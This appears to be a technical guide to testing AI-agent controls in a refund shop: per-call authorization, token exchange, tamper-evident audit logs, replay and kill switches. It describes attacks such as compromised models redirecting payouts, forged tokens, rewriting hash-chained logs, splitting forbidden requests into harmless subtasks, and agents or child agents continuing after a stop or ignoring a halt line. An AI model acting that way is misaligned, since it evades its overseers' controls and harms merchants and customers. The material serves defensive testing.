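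Next, the status agent asks the payout agent to refund the kettle for Ana. Ana and the payout agent are allowed to refund it, but the status agent is not. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) asks whether delegation between agents should carry the first agent's authority, the second's or neither. The shop has to decide this before a tester can say which result is correct.

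If the shop wants the refund blocked, the authorization server has to refuse the token exchange or issue a token that doesn't permit refunds. The tool server can't block it under RFC 8693, because the status agent is now an earlier actor and the server must leave it out of the decision. Ana's token can include the RFC's `may_act` claim, which identifies who is eligible to act for her, and the authorization server can check that claim during the exchange. If the refund goes through, an engineer should look at the exchange before changing the tool server.

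Jobs that run later raise a different problem, because the user's token may expire first. If Ana tells the agent to pay the refund the next morning, once the warehouse confirms the return, her token will have expired by then. The agent could run the job under its own account, but the server would no longer receive Ana's identity. For such cases, RFC 8693 allows a refresh token, which a program can use to get new access tokens while the user is absent. The tester schedules a job, lets the original token expire and checks that the server still receives the identities of both Ana and the agent.

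The tester then repeats the job, but reassigns the kettle order to Ben overnight. The server should refuse because Ana no longer has the right. In a third run, the shop closes Ana's account before the job starts. Token exchange does not tightly link the new token to the old one, and whether revoking the old token also revokes the new one depends on the implementation. A token that the agent obtained the evening before may therefore still work after Ana's own is invalid. Tallam calls the general problem temporal validity and stresses that it can arise without an attacker, since permissions change during normal work.

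Agent identities can change overnight too. If the shop deletes the refund agent and gives its name to a new program, the waiting job could run with the new program's rights. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes identifiers that nobody may reassign, for platforms that host many agents per customer. The tester can delete an agent with a waiting job, create another with the same display name, and check that the job doesn't run as the new agent.

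### Why the server decides on every call

An agent with permission to use the refund tool could still propose the wrong order, too large an amount or somebody else's bank account. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes capability gating, which determines what tools an agent can use, from per-call authorization, which determines whether a particular call may go ahead with the values it contains. Checking the format of those values isn't enough, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a legitimate one.

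A server that checks only a call's tool name and format can have a confused deputy problem even without a shared account, because a customer can also exploit the agent's authority. Suppose a customer asks for the kettle refund to go to a new account, and the model copies that account number into its call. If the server checks only that the agent may make refunds, the customer has redirected the shop's money without stealing a credential.

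Identity propagation doesn't prevent a refund from going to the wrong account. Ana is allowed to refund the kettle, and the token correctly identifies both her and the agent. The server has to compare the destination account with something outside the model's control, such as the account the customer paid from.

In a June study of public source code, Mellafe Zuvic examined whether specific versions of three software packages check the values in a model's proposed call before running it, and refuse the call if the check fails. The packages were LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three limit which tools the agent can use, but none checks the values against an authorization policy by default. LangChain, for instance, looks up the tool by name, usually validates the form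 of the input and then runs the tool.

The study also ran one proposed call with and without such a check. The call came from a fixed output, standing in for a compromised model, and would change the payout account in a simulated merchant system to an attacker's. In the known-bad run, which had no check, LangChain's normal code made the change. ScopeGate, a control that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, refused the same call because the account wasn't on a list of verified ones, and the simulated system recorded no effect.

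A further 48 unauthorized calls tested ScopeGate with look-alike letters, invisible characters, misspelled tool names, strange amounts and missing idempotency keys (identifiers that allow a server to recognise a repeated request). ScopeGate refused all 48. The suite had earlier exposed a fault in a prototype, which accepted the amount NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". The prototype refused amounts above a ceiling, but NaN passed because checking whether it is greater than any number always returns false. The corrected code accepts only finite amounts from zero up to the ceiling. In another test, a language model received the reasons for each refusal and had 40 attempts to find a way through. It made 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all.

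Mellafe Zuvic warns that these zeros hold only for the calls and attacker tested. The same person wrote both the control and the 48 calls. The audit covered public code and default settings, not checks that a developer adds or Stripe's remote server. It does not report a vulnerability in any of the three products.

In the tests, ScopeGate ran inside the application, between the framework and the tools, which corresponds to the shop's harness. If the shop installed it there, it could reproduce all of these results and still have a tool server that pays 150 euros to anyone who calls it directly. Mellafe Zuvic states that the protection holds only if every call that has an effect passes through the check.

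The source of the rules is another weak point. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even if the policy is prepared offline. In the framework of Liu and colleagues, the agent's software submits a proposed policy with its request, such as permission for purchases up to 50 euros. The authorization server must accept the policy, and the receiving server then checks each call against it. If a model drafts the proposal, protection depends on the authorization server and the user who consents. A tester can have the software request a limit of 1,000 euros and check that the authorization server refuses.

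### Sending the call without the model

A drill in *Five Questions, Five Drills* (Wiggers, 2026), published in October, shows why a model's refusal is poor evidence about a server. The drill uses a small insurance-claims agent that Wiggers built on Microsoft Foundry, a platform for running AI agents. The agent has its own managed identity and permission to read one storage container of claims. A separate operator identity can switch that permission on and off. A gateway validates the agent's token and then calls the model under the gateway's own identity.

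Wiggers asked the agent to open a salary file in a personnel container it had no permission to access, and the model declined. The drill then sent the read request directly to the storage service, without the model, and the service returned HTTP 403 (forbidden). Wiggers writes that "only the second result counts".

When the model declined, no request reached the storage service, so the permission check never ran. The 403 came from the component that controls access to the file, and no prompt affects the result of its check.

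A 403 can have other causes, such as a faulty credential, but that is unlikely here because Wiggers's agent could read the claims container. When Wiggers withdrew the agent's permission to read that container, the reads stopped after a delay, which matters for stop controls. They resumed after Wiggers restored the permission, so the permission governs access to the claims. However, the drill tests the agent's own rights. The storage decision doesn't depend on any employee's identity, so the drill couldn't show whether Ana can read Ben's files through the agent.

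For the shop, the tester starts by calling the tool server directly to refund 60 euros for the kettle, using a valid token for Ana and the refund agent. The server should accept this call. Each variant changes one thing in that call.

| Changed call | Likely fault if the refund goes through |
|---|---|
| No token | The server accepts anyone who can connect to it. |
| A token that has expired | The server doesn't check the expiry time. |
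| A token for the order database | The server doesn't check the audience. |
| The toaster order, with Ben's name put into Ana's token and the old signature left in place | The server doesn't verify the signature. |
| A token that permits only reading | The server checks who is calling but not the action. |
| The toaster order, with Ana's unaltered token | The server doesn't check the order. |
| 150 euros, for a more expensive order | The server doesn't enforce the limit. |
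| 90 euros, with a false order total of 90 in the call | The server relies on figures from the caller. |

The forged token has to be sent with the toaster order. Ben isn't allowed to refund the kettle order, so a server that never checks signatures would accept the forged token but still refuse that refund, and the probe would pass despite the missing signature check.

The probe passes only if the server refuses the request and the ledger shows no payout. The stated reason for the refusal is also worth checking, because a misspelled field can cause the server to refuse the request before it looks at the token.

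The tester should confirm that each defective token would have worked without its defect. The expired token should succeed while it is still valid, and the token with the wrong audience should succeed at the order database, for which it was issued. The wrong-audience token also tests for what Kasselman and colleagues call an antipattern, in which a tool forwards the token it received to another service. Forwarding works only if that service accepts tokens intended for a different service.

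Some refunds may need Ana's explicit approval. For these, the tester sends a call that includes "approved: true" but no proof that she approved the refund. According to Kasselman and colleagues, a confirmation in the agent's own interface counts as authorization only if it is tied to a grant from the authorization server. The tool server should therefore refuse the call.

### Permission for one exact action

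An ordinary access token may authorize many refunds until it expires. Someone who copies Ana's token from a log could use it to refund another of her orders. Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for calls among the services behind a tool. These tokens can include details such as the amount, and changing those details makes the token invalid. To probe this, a tester uses a token for a 60-euro refund to request 90 euros. That is within the shop's general limit, so only the link between token and amount can cause a refusal.

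In *KedgeFlow*, He and Yu (2026) tested a stricter design for agents that administer computer systems. A trusted controller checks a proposed action and, if policy permits it, issues a signed grant specifying the action and its exact target and parameters. Before forwarding the action, a gateway compares it with the grant and records in a shared store that the grant has been used. The paper's October evaluation includes twelve tests at this boundary, in which a script plays the compromised agent.

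| Attempt | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An action that policy didn't approve, after planted instructions or a forged approval | 2 | No grant and no change |
| A call with no grant or an invalid one | 2 | No change |
| A valid grant with a different target or different parameters | 2 | Refusal before the permission was used |
| An altered grant, or one for another gateway | 2 | Refusal before the permission was used |
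| 32 simultaneous calls with one grant | 1 | One change and 31 refusals |
| A second call after the first response was lost | 1 | One change, with the second call refused |
| A harmful action under a deliberately permissive policy | 1 | The change went through |
| Three direct attempts to reach the target | 1 | No change |

He and Yu separately counted grants, uses of a permission, requests to the target and completed changes. The counts show where each refused action stopped. Some tests did change the simulated target, which shows that it could be changed and makes the zeros in other tests more convincing.

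A shop will eventually face the situation in the lost-response test, where the target made the change but returned an error. The gateway couldn't determine whether the action had succeeded, so it recorded the outcome as unknown and kept the permission marked as used. A repeated request with a new identifier did not go through. For refunds, this would prevent a double payment, but a refund that did fail would stay unpaid until someone investigated and issued a new permission.

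In a separate test of the shared store, 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 permissions produced exactly one successful use of each. The test sent no actions to a target, so it supports a claim about permissions but not about completed changes.

He and Yu state that the set-up was narrow. Everything ran on one computer, with a simulated target, artificial login and approval data, and no language model. The tests didn't include a store crash, and the three direct attempts don't cover every route around the gateway that a real installation might have. The gateway checks that a grant is genuine and fits the request, but not whether the controller was right to issue it.

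### Permitted actions that do harm

The permissive-policy test shows that correct enforcement doesn't prevent a harmful action that the policy allows. The controller approved the action, the gateway found a valid grant, and the target made the change, all as they were supposed to. Ana can likewise approve a 60-euro refund for a kettle that was never broken. An authorization probe would find nothing wrong, because her identity, the order and the amount are all valid. It would also find nothing wrong if a customer had deceived her into approving the refund.

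Most permitted combinations also remain untested. The table of employees, agents and orders contains 16 calls, while a shop with 40 employees, five agents and 12 tools has 2,400 combinations, even without counting different orders. Results for Ana and Ben probably apply to colleagues whose rights come from the same rule. They apply less well to a manager who can override the limit, because the override may run through different code. The tester should add at least one person for each role and unusual orders, such as archived or unassigned ones. The results also don't cover tools the shop adds later.

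Permitted actions can also combine into something the shop would have refused. Tallam describes two agents that each read a different data set and a third that combines them into an answer neither data set would have revealed alone. Tallam also cites an experiment in which attackers split requests into subtasks that were harmless individually but broke policy together. The attacks succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. In the shop, Ana might have permission to see a customer's address through one tool and a delivery note about their holiday dates through another. Both reads would pass an authorization probe, but a reply that combines them would reveal when the house is empty. To test for this, the shop would need a rule about what a reply may contain, and the oracle would have to check the reply against it.

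## Probing audit separation and replayability

When a permitted refund turns out to be wrong, the shop has to work out who requested it and what the agent had read. It can do this only if the record is independent of the agent (audit separation) and complete enough to follow (replayability).

### Four claims about the record

The shop's audit requirement covers who makes the record, who can change it and whether it includes every attempted refund. To be useful, each entry must also name the right people. A system can meet three of these four conditions and fail the other, so each needs its own probe.

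| Question | Probe | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record? | Send a 60-euro refund with a false description attached. | The log repeats the description instead of the call. |
| Who can change it? | Try to edit and delete entries with every credential available to the agent. | An entry changes or disappears. |
| Does every effect have a record? | Send numbered refunds by every known route, then compare the log with the payment ledger. | A payout has no entry, or an entry has no payout. |
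| Does it name the right principals? | Have Ana and Ben take turns making requests through two agents. | An entry names the wrong employee or agent. |

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an Internet-Draft from May, proposes a way to organise such records. In this design, the user's side records requests and approvals, the agent records its actions and delegations, and the service records the calls it receives. A shared trace identifier links these records, and each one can refer to the event that led to it.

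The tool server's record is the most important of these for the shop. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want it to show the request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". They also separate the audit store from the agent, because an agent's own records may help with debugging but can't settle a dispute with someone who doubts the agent.

### Who writes the record

The tester replaces the model with a stub that proposes a 60-euro refund for a kettle and adds the explanation "20 euros, approved by Ana". The log entry should contain 60 euros, because that is the amount the tool server received. If the entry includes the explanation, it should label it as the agent's statement. The tester then switches off the harness's own logging and repeats the call with a new order. If no entry appears, the record depends on the harness's logging.

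Recorders that run inside the agent's process are a borderline case. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that adds hooks to the libraries an agent uses to contact models and tools. The hooks capture the requests the agent sends, which is better than relying on a framework's summary. The recorder stores each run as a "run capsule", a directory of files that includes the prompts, model responses and tool calls.

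However, the agent's program can write to that directory while it runs, and NovaFabric computes digests of the files only after the program exits. If NovaFabric finds planted links or other special files, it first removes them and marks the capsule as tampered with. But if the program edited an ordinary file during the run, the digests will match the edited version. NovaFabric also offers proxies that record traffic between the agent and its tools, which come closer to audit separation if the agent can't write to their storage.

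### Who can change the record

The tester collects every credential that the agent, its harness or a script it starts could use. With each one, the tester asks the log store directly to edit, delete and insert entries and to shorten the retention period, then compares the log with a copy made beforehand. The tester also sends the same requests to a test copy of the store with an administrator's credential, where they should succeed. If they fail, any earlier refusals may only mean that the tester got the format wrong.

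#### A hash chain with three entries

Even if the agent can't change the log, an administrator or intruder might, so many logs use hashes to make changes visible. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a short, fixed-length value, and for practical purposes different inputs give different values. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

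Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, gives the steps. The software collects a fixed set of fields, including the previous entry's hash, and writes them as text with the field names in alphabetical order. It then computes the SHA-256 hash of that text. With invented hashes, shortened to four characters, three entries might look like this:

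| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, kettle, 60 euros, paid | none | 3f1a |
| 2 | Ben, toaster, 60 euros, paid | 3f1a | 9c07 |
| 3 | Ana, kettle, 150 euros, refused | 9c07 | e52b |

Suppose an intruder changes "Ben" to "Ana" in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes the entry's hash gets 71d8, which doesn't match the stored hash, 9c07. The intruder can replace the stored hash with 71d8, but entry 3 still lists 9c07 as the previous hash. To hide the change, the intruder must also replace 9c07 in entry 3 and recompute that entry's hash, which becomes b660.

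Now nothing inside the log reveals the change. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can produce a consistent chain. The auditor can detect the change only by comparing b660 with a copy of e52b stored somewhere the intruder couldn't reach. The auditor would also need that copy to detect the deletion of entry 3, because the first two entries still form a valid chain.

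The tester can check all this on three altered copies of the log. The first has a changed entry, the second has a changed entry with all later hashes recomputed, and the third lacks the last entry. The verifier should reject all three, but if it reads only the log, it will reject only the first.

A hash also protects only the fields it covers. Microsoft warns that in version 1.0 of its specification, someone can change the approver's identity, the policy version or the hash of the call's arguments without invalidating the entry. Microsoft plans to cover these fields in version 1.1. The list of fields that the hash covers also omits those for the policy decision and the rule that produced it. A tester should therefore change every field in turn, since an auditor may rely on one that the hash doesn't protect.

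#### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without reading the whole log. The software hashes the entries, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one value, the root, remains. If h1, h2 and h3 are the hashes of the three entries and H is the hash function, then in one common construction:

p = H(h1, h2)

root = H(p, h3)

To check entry 2, the auditor needs the entry, h1, h3 and a trusted copy of the root. The auditor computes h2 from the entry, combines h2 with h1 to get p, and combines p with h3. The result must equal the root. In a log with a million entries, this takes about 20 additional hashes.

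Older NovaFabric logs paired a leftover entry with a copy of itself, so the root for three entries was H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h3)). A log with four entries, the last two identical, has the same root, so an auditor who had only the root couldn't tell whether the log contained three entries or four. Newer NovaFabric logs use a construction that avoids this, and the software now stores the number of entries with every root.

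Seyedkazemi Ardebili also distinguishes what three kinds of evidence establish about a capsule. A valid signature shows that somebody with the key signed the capsule, but not who. A timestamp is only a claim unless the verifier trusts the authority that issued it, because anyone can create a certificate and sign a timestamp with any time they choose. A Merkle proof stored inside the capsule shows only that the capsule's log data is internally consistent.

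Hash chains and Merkle trees can't reveal an event that nobody recorded or an entry that was false from the start. If a script pays out 90 euros and creates no entry, every hash in the log is still correct. The hashes are also correct if the tool server writes "Ben" for a refund that Ana requested.

### Does every effect have a record

The tester can look for missing entries with canary refunds. In a test account, the tester requests 40 refunds of 10.01, 10.02 and so on up to 10.40 euros, so the cents identify each one even if the order number gets lost. The tester sends them through every known route, including the refund agent, the payout agent, direct calls to the tool server and a job that runs the next morning. Every fourth request breaks a rule, for example by using Ana's token for one of Ben's orders, so the shop should pay 30 refunds and refuse 10.

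After the 24-hour observation window, the tester compares the log with the payment provider's ledger to find payouts with no log entry and log entries for payouts that never happened. Refused requests don't appear in the ledger, so the tester checks their log entries against a list of the requests.

| Request | Audit log | Ledger | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.01, allowed | Paid | One payout | The records match. |
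| 10.04, forbidden | Refused | No payout | The records match. |
| 10.17, allowed | No entry | One payout | The shop paid a refund without recording it. |
| 10.22, allowed | Paid | No payout | The entry is false, perhaps because the server wrote it before the payment failed. |
| 10.28, forbidden | No entry | No payout | The server refused the call without recording it, or the call never arrived. |
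| 10.31, allowed | Paid, once | Two payouts | One payout has no entry, perhaps because a job paid again after a restart. |

Comparing totals is not enough, because a log that omits refund 10.17 but lists 10.18 twice still has 40 entries. Entry numbers may not help either. Many logs assign a number only when they write an entry, so an event that never reaches the log leaves no gap. For the known-bad run, the tester blocks logging for 10.17 alone and checks that the comparison reports exactly that refund as missing.

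The canaries cover only the routes the tester knows. The shop can also compare the whole ledger with the log every day, which would reveal a real payout that took an unknown route through the same provider. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, treat the completeness of the recorded decisions as a separate claim that independent reviewers must test. Their prototype filled in all 13 evidence fields they had defined, but complete fields in the existing records don't rule out missing records.

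#### When the log itself fails

Some recorders lose entries by design. Microsoft specifies an event queue, separate from its hash chain, that sends governance events to other systems. The queue must never delay the agent's work, so when it is full (at 1,024 events by default), it discards the oldest event and adds it to a count of lost events. NovaFabric likewise lets the agent continue if its recorder fails, and notes the failure in the capsule.

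This is a sensible choice for monitoring, where a logging fault shouldn't halt the business. But it doesn't meet the shop's requirement, because a count of lost events doesn't identify the refunds missing from the log. The shop could instead have the tool server record each request before paying, refuse to pay if it can't write the entry, and add the result afterwards.

To test this, the tester blocks the connection to the log store, sends 2,000 small refund calls and then restores the connection. The probe passes if every attempt eventually has a log entry, including any that the server refused during the outage. If the server can't record those refusals, the shop has to decide whether its requirement allows them to go unrecorded.

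In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) proposes a hash-chained ledger of interactions between agents, in which both sides sign each record. The signatures and hashes protect existing records, but Zhou has to assume that the ledger's operator doesn't leave any out. If the handoff from the refund agent to the payout agent is missing, an auditor can't trace the payout back to Ana, even if every later record is intact.

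Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge similar limits in their architecture, which doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record its actions or of collusion among all the parties. In the shop, the payment provider keeps the ledger, so the ledger offers some protection against a tool server that omits entries.

### Does the record name the right people

For the last part, the tester can reuse the runs from the identity propagation probe, this time comparing each log entry with a list of who made the request and which agents handled it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz use separate fields for the acting agent, the person it acts for and the full chain of delegation, so that one can't overwrite another.

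Such fields are easy to mix up. The text defines the `sub` claim in an access token as the user, but its sample token has the agent in `sub` and names the user only in the delegation chain. A log that copies `sub` into its "employee" field would record the user for tokens that follow the definition, but the agent for tokens like the sample. The tester should therefore include every kind of token that the tool server accepts.

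### Four meanings of replay

The shop's replayability requirement asks only for a reconstruction of past events. Developers also use "replay" for three other checks, which support different conclusions.

| Meaning | What runs again | What a match supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Nothing | The records contain the events in the right order. |
| Recomputing the policy decision | The policy program | The recorded inputs and policy lead to the recorded decision. |
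| Re-running with recorded model outputs | The harness | Given the same model outputs, the software makes the same calls. |
| Re-running the model | The model | The model can produce a similar output again. |

Product names don't always make clear whether a replay mode runs the agent's program again. Three of NovaFabric's five replay modes run nothing: "forensic" displays the record, "semantic" scores the similarity of recorded texts, and "exact" reports whether a run meets the conditions for exact repetition. Only "mocked" and "intervention" replay can execute the program again.

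Security engineers also use "replay" for an attack in which somebody resends a valid message, hoping the server will accept it twice. The prototype that Gong and colleagues tested rejected all four attempts to reuse an authorization token. That result supports a claim about double spending, but it doesn't show that a reviewer could reconstruct the original payment.

#### Reconstructing what happened

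The tester runs one refund in the fixture and keeps a separate transcript of it. The tester then edits the customer's message and the order record in the live data, as might happen in normal business. A reviewer who didn't see the run receives only the stored records and lists the inputs, proposed calls and results in order. The oracle compares that list with the transcript.

For the known-bad run, the tester removes the customer's message from the records. The reviewer should report the gap rather than fill it with the edited message from the live system. Records that contain only hashes will also fail unless the shop keeps the originals elsewhere. Zhou's ledger, for instance, stores hashes of inputs and outputs to protect privacy and relies on the parties to produce the content during an investigation.

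#### Recomputing the policy decision

A policy program applies fixed rules, so the same inputs should always give the same decision. But preserving all the inputs is difficult. If the tool server refuses a request for 150 euros on Monday and the shop raises its limit to 200 on Tuesday, replaying Monday's request under the new limit would allow it.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a signed receipt for each action to solve this. The receipt identifies the agent's delegation and the exact version of each set of rules that applied, so an auditor can re-evaluate the action under the same rules. They assume the receipts reach an append-only store, so the shop would still have to test whether any are missing. Kuehlewind and Birkholz add records of every permission change, from which an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do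 at any moment in the run.

Using the same example, the tester has the server refuse 150 euros, raises the limit to 200, and recomputes the decision from the stored records. The result must again be a refusal. In the known-bad run, the tester deliberately recomputes with the new limit, which gives an approval, and the oracle must report that this differs from the recorded decision.

Data other than the limit can change too. If the shop reassigns Ana's order to Ben overnight, the records must show that it was Ana's when she made the request. Gong and colleagues also store a fixed reason code with each decision, separate from the model's explanation. The tester should recompute both the decision and the code, because comparing decisions alone would not distinguish a refusal for an expired token from a refusal for the amount.

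#### Re-running with recorded model outputs

In this kind of replay, the harness runs again but receives the model outputs from the record. NovaFabric's mocked replay also supplies many tool results from the record. By default, it stops with an error if the program makes a model call that has no recorded response, makes a tool call that matches nothing in the record, or leaves a recorded response unused.

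The tester first replays an unchanged run. The harness must make the same tool calls in the same order with the same values, and the ledger must show no new payout. Next, the tester deletes one recorded model response, and the replay must stop. Finally, the tester alters the harness to round 60.40 euros down to 60, and the oracle must report the changed call.

The replay should run on a network with no connection to the real payment provider. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them. Its permissive option also lets a replay continue after a mismatch, and some model calls can then go to the real model provider.

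Replay also depends on how much the recorder stored. For some kinds of tool, NovaFabric keeps full results only at its more detailed recording levels and otherwise stores a digest. A replay can't recover a result from its digest, so the tester should use a capsule recorded with the settings the shop uses. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's report presents no new experiments and leaves a fresh evaluation of tool replay to future work.

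### Why the same model can give a different answer

The fourth kind of replay reruns the model to try to reproduce its output. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the system chooses each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature zero, it normally chooses the highest-scoring token, so one might expect the same prompt to produce the same text every time.

Rerunning a model on the same input may not reproduce its output, partly because computers round the results of arithmetic, which makes the order of additions matter. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model performs many additions to calculate each token's score, and their order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the provider is processing at the same time. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with almost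 equal scores ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text. The provider can also change the model or its software while keeping the same model name.

Zhou measured the variation in a study published in March by repeatedly sending the same prompts to nine models at temperature zero through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers. Zhou scored each pair of answers by the share of character positions that matched, with 1 meaning the texts were identical.

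| Comparison | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with itself | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with itself | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 with itself | 0.617 |
| DeepSeek V3 with itself | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 with itself | 0.169 |
| Different models with each other | 0.114 |

This score exaggerates some differences because one extra word near the beginning shifts every later character. On a measure of shared words, repeated answers from the same model averaged 0.710 and answers from different models averaged 0.321. Zhou reports 5,400 calls, but nine models, 100 prompts and ten repetitions would require 9,000. The ranking may also reflect the providers' systems as much as the models, and newer models may behave differently.

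For code, the scores were either above 0.95 or below 0.5, as would be expected if two answers stay identical until one token differs and then diverge. Exact repetition is possible under tighter control. Zhou cites EigenAI, a system that produced identical outputs on fixed types of GPU. An organization that rents access to a model usually can't control the hardware that closely.

Zhou proposes using re-runs to check whether an agent used the model it declared. In tests on three small open models with hidden backdoors, comparing outputs detected the altered model at least 90% of the time in every configuration. But the threshold for accepting prose answers, a score of 0.10 or more, looks too low because answers from different models scored 0.114 on average.

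For the refund agent, comparing the proposed calls makes more sense than comparing the wording. The tester could give the model the recorded context 50 times and count how often it proposes refunding 60 euros for the kettle. If 48 runs do, the recorded proposal was typical, but that isn't evidence that the record is genuine. Nor is a different proposal on one re-run evidence of tampering.

### What can be derived from records

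In the method described earlier for verifying records of agents' actions, Mih separates what people must define first from what a program can derive from the records. The program receives the exact bytes of the records, a list of the records required, the rules for comparing them and the versions of any vocabularies they use. Given the same inputs, any two correct programs must reach the same result.

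Such a program can check that a refund record refers to the right permission record by recomputing the permission record's digest. It can also combine the individual results into an overall verdict, if somebody has written a rule that covers every case, including missing records. But somebody has to specify that employee 17 in the chat system and employee 42 in the refund system are both Ana before the program can use that fact. The shop also has to decide whether "completed" means that the provider accepted the instruction or captured the payment.

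Mih excludes model outputs from this process except as records under examination. If the shop asks a second language model whether a refund was justified, it can store the answer but can't use it to determine the verdict, because another run might produce a different answer.

A faithful replay of complete records can still reproduce a wrong decision. Suppose the shop's rule sets a limit of 100 euros, but somebody had entered 1,000 by mistake when the agent requested 150. Recomputing the decision with the recorded policy gives an approval, which matches the log. The reviewer will find the mistake only by comparing the recorded limit with the shop's rule.

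An agent can also make errors while staying within its authorized amount. Kaul and colleagues give the example of a refund that should have gone to a manager or waited for the customer's consent. If the shop writes those conditions as rules, a program can check them too.

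## Probing kill switches and other stop controls

An audit log helps the shop explain wrong refunds afterwards, but if the agent is still paying them out, somebody has to stop it first. A stop control usually gives quick feedback, such as a dashboard that shows the agent as stopped, but that feedback can be wrong. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece, imagines a military logistics system whose main interface acknowledges a stop while a delegated agent keeps changing shipments through another service. A probe therefore has to measure how long effects continue after the stop.

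### A deadline for the last effect

The requirement is that after an operator triggers the stop at time t, no refund takes effect later than t + d. The shop should base d on the loss it can accept, not on the speed of its current system. If the agent can pay two refunds a second of up to 100 euros each, a d of 5 seconds limits the loss after a stop to about 1,000 euros.

The probe times a stop from when the operator presses the button. Timing it from when the system acknowledges the stop would leave out the delay before the acknowledgement and make the control look faster than it is.

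The shop also has to decide when a refund takes effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) uses the commit point, after which the tool can no longer revoke the action on its own. Suppose the payment provider accepts an instruction in the afternoon and pays it overnight. If the shop can cancel the instruction until the payout, the refund takes effect overnight, and the stop has to include the cancellation. If the shop can't cancel it, the refund takes effect in the afternoon. Whether a ledger entry counts as a violation can therefore depend on how the shop defines when a refund takes effect.

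### What each kind of stop leaves running

"Stopping the agent" can refer to several components, and each can stop while effects continue elsewhere.

| What the operator stops | What can still cause a refund |
|---|---|
| The model | Calls that it proposed earlier and the harness has yet to carry out |
| The harness | Scripts in separate processes, and requests that the tool server has already accepted |
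| The shop's own queue | Instructions that have already left it for the payment provider |
| The refund agent, but not its child agents | The payout agent, which continues with the jobs it received |
| The agent's credential | Tokens derived from it earlier, stored permissions, and accepted jobs that no longer check it |

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper by Oren Perez, argues that stopping a model's output doesn't recall instructions already issued, and that stopping the servers that run the model leaves the agent's program running. According to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut agents' links to the infrastructure that runs their models.

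Several stop controls used together can still fail to prevent an effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the agent's token and detects that the local process has exited. All three events did occur, but a queue had already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote worker can still act on it.

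Killing the remote worker may also stop valid work it is processing for someone else. If the operator needs to stop only Ana's task, Ben's refunds should continue, which the tester can check by running a separate series of refunds for Ben. A switch meant to stop the whole agent must end both series.

Zhu and Wang propose a fence, a check at the receiving service that refuses any action that depends on withdrawn authority. They ran 17 tests of late effects without real providers. The late effect still got through in the two tests that only cancelled the task and in one that withdrew authority only at its source. When a fence was added to that withdrawal, the receiving service refused the late effect, even after a restart.

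A stop can also be a request to the model. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) defines a "halt" line that a server can include in its reply to tell an agent to stop its current operation. This can help when the server has no other way to reach the agent's operator. However, an agent that ignores the line keeps its access, so a test of the line measures how often agents comply.

### A series of numbered refunds

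The probe of the shop's switch replaces the model with a stub that proposes a canary refund every two seconds. As in the audit probe, the cents in each refund's amount serve as its number. The stub must keep proposing refunds after the stop, because otherwise the refunds might end even if the switch didn't work.

In the known-good run, nobody presses the button and every refund appears. In the known-bad run, the tester disconnects the button from the mechanism behind it. The refunds must then continue past the deadline, and the probe must report a failure.

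In an invented run with d set to 5 seconds, the operator presses the button 21 seconds after the start.

| Seconds from start | Event |
|---|---|
| 16.0 | The tool server receives refund 8, gets no answer from the provider and queues a retry. |
| 20.6 | The provider pays refund 10. |
| 21.0 | The operator presses the button. |
| 21.4 | The dashboard shows "stopped". |
| 22.0 | The harness, which hasn't yet received the stop, sends refund 11. |
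| 22.7 | The provider pays refund 11. |
| 23.1 | The harness stops sending calls. |
| 26.0 | The deadline passes. |
| 33.5 | The retry succeeds, and the provider pays refund 8. |

The last effect came 12.5 seconds after the stop, so the switch failed. A tester who looked only for the highest-numbered refund would have found number 11, paid after 1.7 seconds, and reported a pass. A tester who watched the ledger for only 10 seconds after the stop, instead of until the overnight payouts were complete, would also have reported a pass.

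Zhu and Wang use the verdict "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and they don't let a timeout change it to a success. They also explain why empty queues can mislead. If the first queue reports that it is empty just before it sends a message, and the second reports the same just before it accepts that message, both reports are true but work is still under way. The tester can avoid this mistake by accounting for each numbered refund as paid, refused or cancelled.

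Clock differences matter near the deadline. If the operator's and provider's clocks may differ by 0.3 seconds, a payout recorded 4.9 seconds after the stop is inconclusive. The tester also needs a rule for events recorded at the same time as the stop. In a test described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), an arrival in the same millisecond as the stop counts as "after" it.

#### Why the worst case matters

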